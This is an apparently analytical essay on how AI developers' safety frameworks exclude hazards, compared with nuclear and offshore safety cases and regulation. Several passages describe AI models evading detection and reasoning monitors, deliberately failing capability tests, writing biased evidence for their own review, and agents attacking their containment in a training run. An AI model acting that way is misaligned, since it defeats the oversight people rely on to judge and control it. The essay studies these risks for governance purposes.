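Cohere left out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, arguing that studies of these risks were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This is a poor reason to exclude a hazard, because weak studies leave the size of the risk unknown. Cohere might have had a better argument if it had shown that its own models lacked the necessary abilities. It also did not say what evidence would change its mind.

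The scores need some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and it assessed what the companies promised in their frameworks, not what they did. Google DeepMind's 10% also looks too low. In the same assessment, SaferAI credits it as the only company to cover all four suggested areas of risk and praises it for dividing up loss of control, which nearly meets the criterion.

SaferAI's scores for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover their 2025 frameworks, which have since changed. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind added its "tracked" capability levels in April 2026, and OpenAI published a second framework in May and later began rewriting the first. Earlier revisions were not always improvements. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would"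 to "may" in several places, without explaining why.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework covers the Code's four risks and defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. California's threshold also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's summary of the law omits. An incident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 100 would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's.

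The new framework explains some exclusions better than the old one did. OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical weapons and gives reasons for doing less about nuclear ones. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and secret knowledge, and OpenAI cannot fully study the subject without access to classified information. These are sensible reasons to give nuclear weapons a lower priority, but they are weaker for radiological weapons, which the framework covers in the same passage. A device that spreads radioactive material doesn't need fissile material or secret designs. OpenAI promises more research on the risks from both kinds of weapon.

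The Code requires measurable, capability-based tiers for manipulation, as for the other three named risks, and an estimate of its probability and severity. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and makes such estimates only for the other three risks. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence campaigns better than testing beforehand. That may be true, since the damage depends on how many people an operator reaches and whether they believe the message. OpenAI's public framework still seems to fall short of the Code, though the AI Office receives a fuller version that may contain more.

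The tiers for loss of control have a different problem, because a model that belongs in the second of the three might hide the abilities that would put it there. One criterion for that tier is that the model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI partly deals with this by treating test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, and by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but testers still have to notice enough to become suspicious.

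OpenAI names its new framework as the one that California's SB 53 requires, and keeps its Preparedness Framework alongside it, partly for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Having two documents lets a company experiment without turning every idea into a legal duty, but some of its strongest promises may then be in the document that California can't enforce.

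### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards, or set a higher threshold for them, because of what other developers do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found several versions in the 2025 frameworks:

- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had a similarly dangerous model. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.
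- Google DeepMind could take account of how much risk its model added compared with competitors' models when it decided on a release.
- Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario.
- OpenAI could adjust its requirements after another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

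The companies argue that a safeguard does little good if an attacker can simply use another model, while it still blocks some legitimate users and costs money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage against less careful ones. If customers moved to the less careful developers, the public might be less safe.

The weakness of this argument is that every company can use it at once. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and one removes its safeguards. Each of the other four can truthfully say that removing its own would add little risk, because attackers already have an alternative. Once all five have removed their safeguards, no company can restore the protection by acting alone, including the one that removed them first.

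Standards can also slip gradually. If each of five successive releases adds 10% to the risk of the one before, the last is about 61% riskier than the starting point, though no developer accepted more than a 10% increase. A fixed baseline avoids this. In its new framework, OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't make OpenAI's model look safer. Similarly, SB 53 doesn't let a developer exclude dangerous information merely because another company's model would provide it.

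Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now consider delaying only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky also argued that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, because staff have a strong reason not to find danger if that finding would automatically stop the company's work.

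SaferAI gives Anthropic credit for explaining the change at length, which xAI had not done. The distortion Karnofsky describes is also real, and TEPCO's treatment of its tsunami estimates is an example. But a company can respond by giving the assessment to people who lose nothing if the work stops. Removing the consequence makes it easier for staff to report a danger but less certain that anyone will act on the report.

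The prediction about competitors is harder to check. It depends on a pause lasting long enough for Anthropic to lose its position, and on no other developer also pausing. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that a leading developer can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, but they were too short to show what would happen if fixing the safeguards took a year.

A developer that signs the EU Code has less room for such clauses than its own policy suggests. It commits to proceed only if its model's systemic risks are acceptable, and the Code makes no exception for developers with less careful competitors. But the developer writes its own acceptance criteria, and could try to define a risk as acceptable if it adds little to what other models already pose. The AI Office would then have to decide whether that definition is adequate, and its decision would affect every signatory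 with a similar clause.

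## Where the cases differ, and what carries over to AI

The eight cases differ in why people left a hazard out, what proof they offered for the safeguards, and who checked that proof.

| Case | Ground for exclusion | Safety function | Evidence that it was met | Who judged it | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear screening | Too rare, too mild even without safeguards, or physically impossible | Keep radiation doses below set levels | Fault analysis under pessimistic assumptions; equipment tests | ONR | Periodic review; new data on the hazard |
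| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | Very low probability; quick repair of the power supply | Cool the fuel and confine radioactive material | General confidence in the design and in repairs | Regulators, some with a duty to promote nuclear power | No firm rule; the accidents did |
| Piper Alpha and the Nimrod | Managers did not expect the worst fire; engineers rated an explosion "improbable" | Shelter the crew; put out a fire | Nimrod: documents that nobody checked properly. Offshore now: leak tests and inspections | Nimrod: project team and adviser. Offshore now: HSE, with an independent verifier | Nimrod: the loss of the aircraft. Offshore now: a material change |
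| Attacks on nuclear plants | Attackers stronger than the specified force | Stop the specified force from causing a release | Mock attacks | US: the NRC, with a growing role for operators | A new assessment of the threat |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model lacks stealth and situational awareness | None stated, though the argument relied on oversight | 16 tests of the two abilities | Google DeepMind; later, outside reviewers | The end of a four-month limit |
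| Biological misuse | Claude Mythos 5 cannot replace scarce experts | Deny novices sustained help with weapons | Attempts by outsiders to break the safeguards | Anthropic, with some outside review | A stronger model; a universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's training runs | OpenAI gave little weight to attacks on outsiders | Contain the agents and alert staff in time | Attempts to break out; a replay of the July attack | Senior managers; outside assessors with limited access | An incident; a move to wider deployment |
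| EU and US rules | The harm falls outside a legal definition | EU: keep systemic risk acceptable. States: make developers keep their promises | EU: a report to the AI Office. States: a published framework | The developer first, then the authorities | EU: conditions that the developer must list. States: a new model |

AI developers excluded hazards because they thought a model could not or would not do something, or because the hazard fell outside a definition. None of these exclusions relies on a measured frequency. The developers also judged most of their own arguments, whereas ONR and HSE judge the arguments an operator makes.

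Even a regulator may revisit its own rules only after an accident. *Recent Changes to ONR's Safety Assessment Principles* (Thompson, Allmark and colleagues, 2015) links the revision of the principles to a recommendation the regulator made in 2011, after the Fukushima accident.

Many critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different for such comparisons to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often cite the same differences: software is intangible and hard to inspect, AI develops quickly, private companies lead the work, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

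Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, shows what has failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason to study Fukushima but a weaker reason to copy ONR's rules, which will work for AI only if the conditions they depend on also hold there. Much of the literature Hatz reviews is about weapons, rivalry between states and international agreements. Newer works on domestic safety regulation are more relevant, and Hatz finds them quite optimistic. One proposal would require developers to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds. The optimism is about what regulators could do, so it is not yet evidence that such rules work for AI.

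### What industrial screening depends on

An operator that screens hazards usually knows what is on its site, has some data on how often things go wrong, and assesses a design that changes slowly. It can also identify barriers that fail independently. These conditions often hold only approximately, as Fukushima showed, but without them the numbers in a nuclear safety case would mean little.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a generic AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They considered estimating the risk of loss of control by dividing the path to it into steps and giving each step a probability, but concluded this would not work. There is no established way to choose the steps, there is no past catastrophe from which to estimate a frequency, and tests of a model's inclination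 to misbehave are still immature.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, write that traditional hazard analysis has worked best on predictable systems that do not learn or develop new abilities. AI models are unpredictable and can learn or develop new abilities, but some exclusions and some proofs that a safeguard works can still be useful.

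### General-purpose models

An operator can exclude toxic gas from a nearby tank as a hazard by calculating that the harm would be mild even if the whole tank leaked. The tank's capacity limits the size of the leak, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent limit because nobody can list everything people will use it for. Its developer therefore can't exclude a hazard by showing that the worst case is mild. The developer can still argue that the model lacks a particular ability, but only if it has tested for that ability.

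Demonstrations that safeguards work are less affected. A developer can specify that a safeguard must deny novices sustained help with making a pathogen, then test whether it does, without listing every other use of the model. The test does not cover harms the safeguard was not meant to prevent, so the developer must still search systematically for hazards.

Knowing how people will use a model makes both approaches easier. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety case has to cover the whole system around a model, including the people who use it and those it affects. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. One of the paper's examples is a model that recommends doses of a drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A sudden change in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

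The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers altered the training to penalise large changes, and the figure fell to 8%. That is an improvement, but it is still more than twice the clinicians' rate and doesn't show that the model is safe. The test is still clear because the medical setting determines which recommendations are dangerous.

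The setting can also justify excluding a hazard. If a hospital's program accepts only patient measurements and returns only a dose, its developer can reasonably leave weapons misuse out of the risk assessment. The developer could not make that argument about a chatbot, even if both products used the same underlying model.

Habli and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are worrying in any setting. They compare a dangerous ability to a common-cause failure, because it can cause problems whatever the application. The company that trains a model therefore has to assess the model's abilities, and the company that builds a product with it has to assess its use in that product.

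### Changes after release

Inability arguments become outdated when the model or its tools change, and evidence for a safeguard can become outdated just as quickly. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that gives its staff a new model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one, which suddenly creates a gap between the model's abilities and the safeguards.

This doesn't invalidate either approach, but both need a review whenever the model or its tools change. If reviews were annual, a model introduced a month after one review would go unreviewed for eleven months. Unexpected behaviour should also prompt a review. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that developers decide beforehand which events count as reportable incidents, which would make it harder to dismiss an event afterwards.

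Gradual changes are harder to notice. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues analyse, one set of policies controls what agents may do, how people review the agents' code and when monitors raise an alert. Staff under pressure to work faster may add exceptions, remove alerts that seem useless and keep the number of reviewers the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision can be sensible, but they all weaken the safeguards.

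Suppose four independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous changes, so that together they miss one in 10,000. If the same pressures raise each miss rate to 20%, together they miss 16 in 10,000, although no single safeguard has broken.

The paper derives this pattern from public documents and does not show that it has happened at any company. To find out whether it has, an auditor would need regular figures, such as the number and age of exceptions, the delay between an alert and a response, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures could help an attacker.

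### Models that other people can copy

A nuclear operator can shut down its plant and account for its fuel, but an AI developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies of its weights. Hatz notes that even researchers who compare controlling AI chips with controlling uranium see no direct nuclear parallel to releasing trained weights.

Once other people have copies of a model, the developer's safeguards no longer apply to those copies, so most demonstrations that the safeguards work no longer hold. Excluding a hazard can still be justified, but only if the exclusion also covers whatever people later do to the model. A developer that plans to publish a model could first offer it through its own systems. Users would then discover abilities that the tests had missed while the developer could still withdraw the model.

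### Attackers and hazards without frequencies

When attackers could cause a hazard, its rarity in the past is not a good reason to exclude it. But industry already handles some hazards without estimating how often they occur. A nuclear operator can design for the largest credible pipeline explosion, and a US reactor designer has to assume that an airliner hits the plant. So a lack of frequency data doesn't by itself prevent an AI developer from showing that its safeguards work.

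These methods replace the frequency with a limit that designers can specify, such as the pressure in a pipe or the number of attackers. AI developers can likewise specify a person who tries to misuse a model, such as the novice in the example biological safety case. They can then test whether the safeguards would stop that person.

The comparison is less reassuring when many people can attack easily. A group that attacks a nuclear plant has to go there, and will probably get only one chance. Someone attacking a chatbot can try thousands of times and publish whatever works. If safeguards stop 99.99% of attempts and people make a million attempts a year, 100 will succeed. The developer therefore has to specify the number of attempts as well as the attacker's skill. Governments deal with stronger attackers for nuclear plants, but for AI it is often unclear whether anyone does.

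The attacker is even harder to specify for loss of control, because the attacker's abilities are those of the model itself. A developer can assume that the model will try to escape, and test the safeguards by having people or other models attack them in its place. This test is useful if the model is no more capable than the testers, but it provides much less evidence if the model can find methods that the testers could not.

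Safety engineers disagree about how closely to combine safety with security. Feakins and colleagues object to the idea of a "national security safety case", because safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. Habli and colleagues want the two fields to work more closely together, partly because of AI's cyber abilities. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers, so they may differ only in emphasis. In OpenAI's July incident, the agents were both the system under test and the attackers, which supports closer work between the two fields.

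### Models that can undermine oversight

Unlike a flood, a capable model might deliberately fail a test to appear less capable than it is, and it may write some of the evidence that people use to judge it. This is the most serious obstacle to applying industrial methods to AI, because it weakens both the tests used to justify excluding a hazard and the monitoring used to show that safeguards work.

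Some of these problems can arise without any intention to deceive. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a coding agent's explanation reaches the reviewer together with its code. The reviewer may then check whether the code matches the explanation without asking whether the change is safe. Over several months, agents may also write many of the tests the company uses to check later code, so any consistent bias would become part of the tests.

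A developer can still demonstrate safeguards that depend less on the model's cooperation. For example, it can cut off an agent's internet access, keep records that the agent cannot alter, and have reviewers examine important code before they read the agent's explanation. These measures also need testing, and a model with strong cyber abilities may get around the technical ones. But the evidence that they work does not depend on the model being honest.

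### Turning a hazard into a safety constraint

Analysts can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify a safeguard's requirements without estimating any frequencies. The method treats safety as a control problem. A controller, such as a safety team, gives instructions and receives feedback. Harm can follow if either is late or wrong, even when every component works.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then the system states that could lead to them. The analyst turns each hazardous state into a constraint that the system must satisfy, then draws a diagram of who controls what, looks for instructions that could be unsafe, and works out why someone might give them.

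One hazard in the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the safeguards must match or exceed those abilities at all times. A further constraint is that if a model outgrows its safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle.

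The safety team could break this constraint by stopping an agent too late. The alert might wait in a queue, or the team might need approval from a manager who is asleep. To stop the agent in time, the company needs

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm**

If an agent could cause serious harm in 45 minutes, a 20-minute delay before the alert and a 30-minute approval process would together take too long to prevent it. Reducing the monitor's error rate would not help. The company would have to shorten one of the delays or make the agent's work take effect more slowly.

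Carlucci and colleagues read AI developers' safety frameworks together with laws and other public documents. They found references to a power to pause or restrict a model, but no named person or team who could use it, although the documents did name someone who could expand a deployment. The companies may have assigned the power to pause internally, but outsiders cannot check.

A company that uses STPA still has to measure its model's abilities, because it cannot match safeguards to abilities it does not know about. Different analysts may also produce different lists of hazards. The team used a language model to suggest some of the failure scenarios and warns that its list may be incomplete. It also declined to rank the hazards by likelihood and severity, because the necessary data are not public. STPA can therefore help a company find hazards, but it cannot yet help the company decide which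 ones to set aside.

The framework by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues leaves out some of the hardest cases. It does not try to solve alignment, and does not yet fully cover groups of agents or systems that improve themselves. Carlucci and colleagues used another method to study gradual drift, and note that the method assumes nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls.

### Safety cases without hazard analysis

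Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases take their name from an industrial method but include too little of its hazard analysis. Supporters recommend the method partly because nuclear power and other industries use it. But if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the method's industrial record gives little reason to trust the result. For example, the 2024 template for cyber inability arguments offers evidence for a claim of no risk from new cyberattacks but no argument connecting the two.

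Feakins and colleagues say developers should eliminate a hazard if they can, reduce its likelihood or severity if they cannot, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. If a developer cannot remove every useful fact about weapons from its training data, it could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add another safeguard for requests that get through, and record the remaining risk. A reviewer could use this record to see why the developer kept each safeguard and what it expected the safeguard to do.

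They also ask who decides which harms count. A model with a slightly wrong goal might give one person bad advice or cost a company billions. If the safety case covers only catastrophes, it may leave out the bad advice, even though both harms have the same cause and the smaller one could be an early warning of the larger one.

The criticism is largely fair, since published frameworks describe few systematic searches for hazards. But copying industry more closely would not guarantee safety, because there is little direct evidence that safety cases work there. Feakins and colleagues also start their example with two hazards that AI researchers already discuss, deceptive models and mass-casualty weapons. The example shows how to organise an argument, but not that hazard analysis would reveal dangers developers have missed.

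Their use of ALARP is less convincing. They note that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and suggest that ALARP helps because a developer may stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate. Even if the harm is finite, ALARP would justify an enormous cost, because a measure that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average in a world of eight billion people. A society would first have to decide how much risk of this kind it will tolerate.

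### When leaving a hazard out is reasonable

No developer has enough specialists to prove that its system is safe in every scenario. Suppose a team can examine 50 scenarios thoroughly before a release. If a rule requires proof of safety for 500, each will get a tenth of the attention, including the few that could kill thousands of people. Excluding minor or implausible scenarios can therefore make a system safer.

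Demanding too much proof can also produce empty documents, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, a critic of AI safety cases, thinks such cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case requires collecting evidence about risk. Both sides have reason to object to a document written only to obtain approval, as the Nimrod's safety case shows.

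If a safe version of the sepsis program would save lives, requiring its developer to study unrelated weapons scenarios would delay its release, leading to deaths and preventing no harm. Habli and colleagues include benefits in their argument for this reason, but they would reject a system that leaves one group with all the risk and none of the benefit.

An exclusion can be proportionate if the developer explains it and others can challenge it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that OpenAI left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework because OpenAI judged that the risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Others can dispute that reason, but it does not show that OpenAI's other safeguards deal with persuasion adequately.

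Proportionality can also become an excuse for weaker rules. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this is happening in nuclear regulation, to serve the AI industry. They write that AI companies want between five and fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028, while a nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years to develop. In May 2025, a US executive order required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also criticized the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and the model behind it, which assumes that any dose carries some risk.

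Critics of that principle say it makes operators spend heavily to avoid tiny doses. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that it already takes cost and feasibility into account, so regulators should keep it and correct excessive caution where it occurs. They also fear that a government eager to win an AI race will exaggerate the benefits of new reactors and accept more risk to people living nearby.

Their evidence shows political pressure more clearly than it shows a fall in safety. A regulator can still reject an application it has no time to assess, though a deadline makes this harder. They also go too far in saying the public would get none of the intended benefits, since people use the AI services that the reactors would power. But they are right that companies that gain from a project should not decide how much risk its neighbours must accept, and the same applies to a developer that wants to release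 a model.

Britain's regulator, ONR, faces similar pressure. It says the revision of its principles supports its aim to be a regulator "enabling innovation and growth". In the draft, ONR still asks operators to justify each exclusion, so the revision does not necessarily lower its standards overall.

Guerra and Khlaaf also object to plans to write nuclear licensing documents with generative AI. Some of their evidence about errors comes from older models such as GPT-4o, so current models may do better. Greater accuracy would not answer their main objection, which is that the people responsible for a plant come to understand its dangers by preparing its safety case. If a model writes the case, they may approve an exclusion they could not explain.

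AI can still help with parts of the work. ONR (2025) planned a phase of "AI-enhanced drafting" for its own principles, followed by public consultation. Editing general principles is less risky than deciding which faults to leave out of a particular reactor's safety analysis. When people make that decision, or when a developer decides to leave a dangerous ability out of a risk assessment, a model could suggest hazards they have missed, but a named person should have to defend each exclusion to an independent reviewer.
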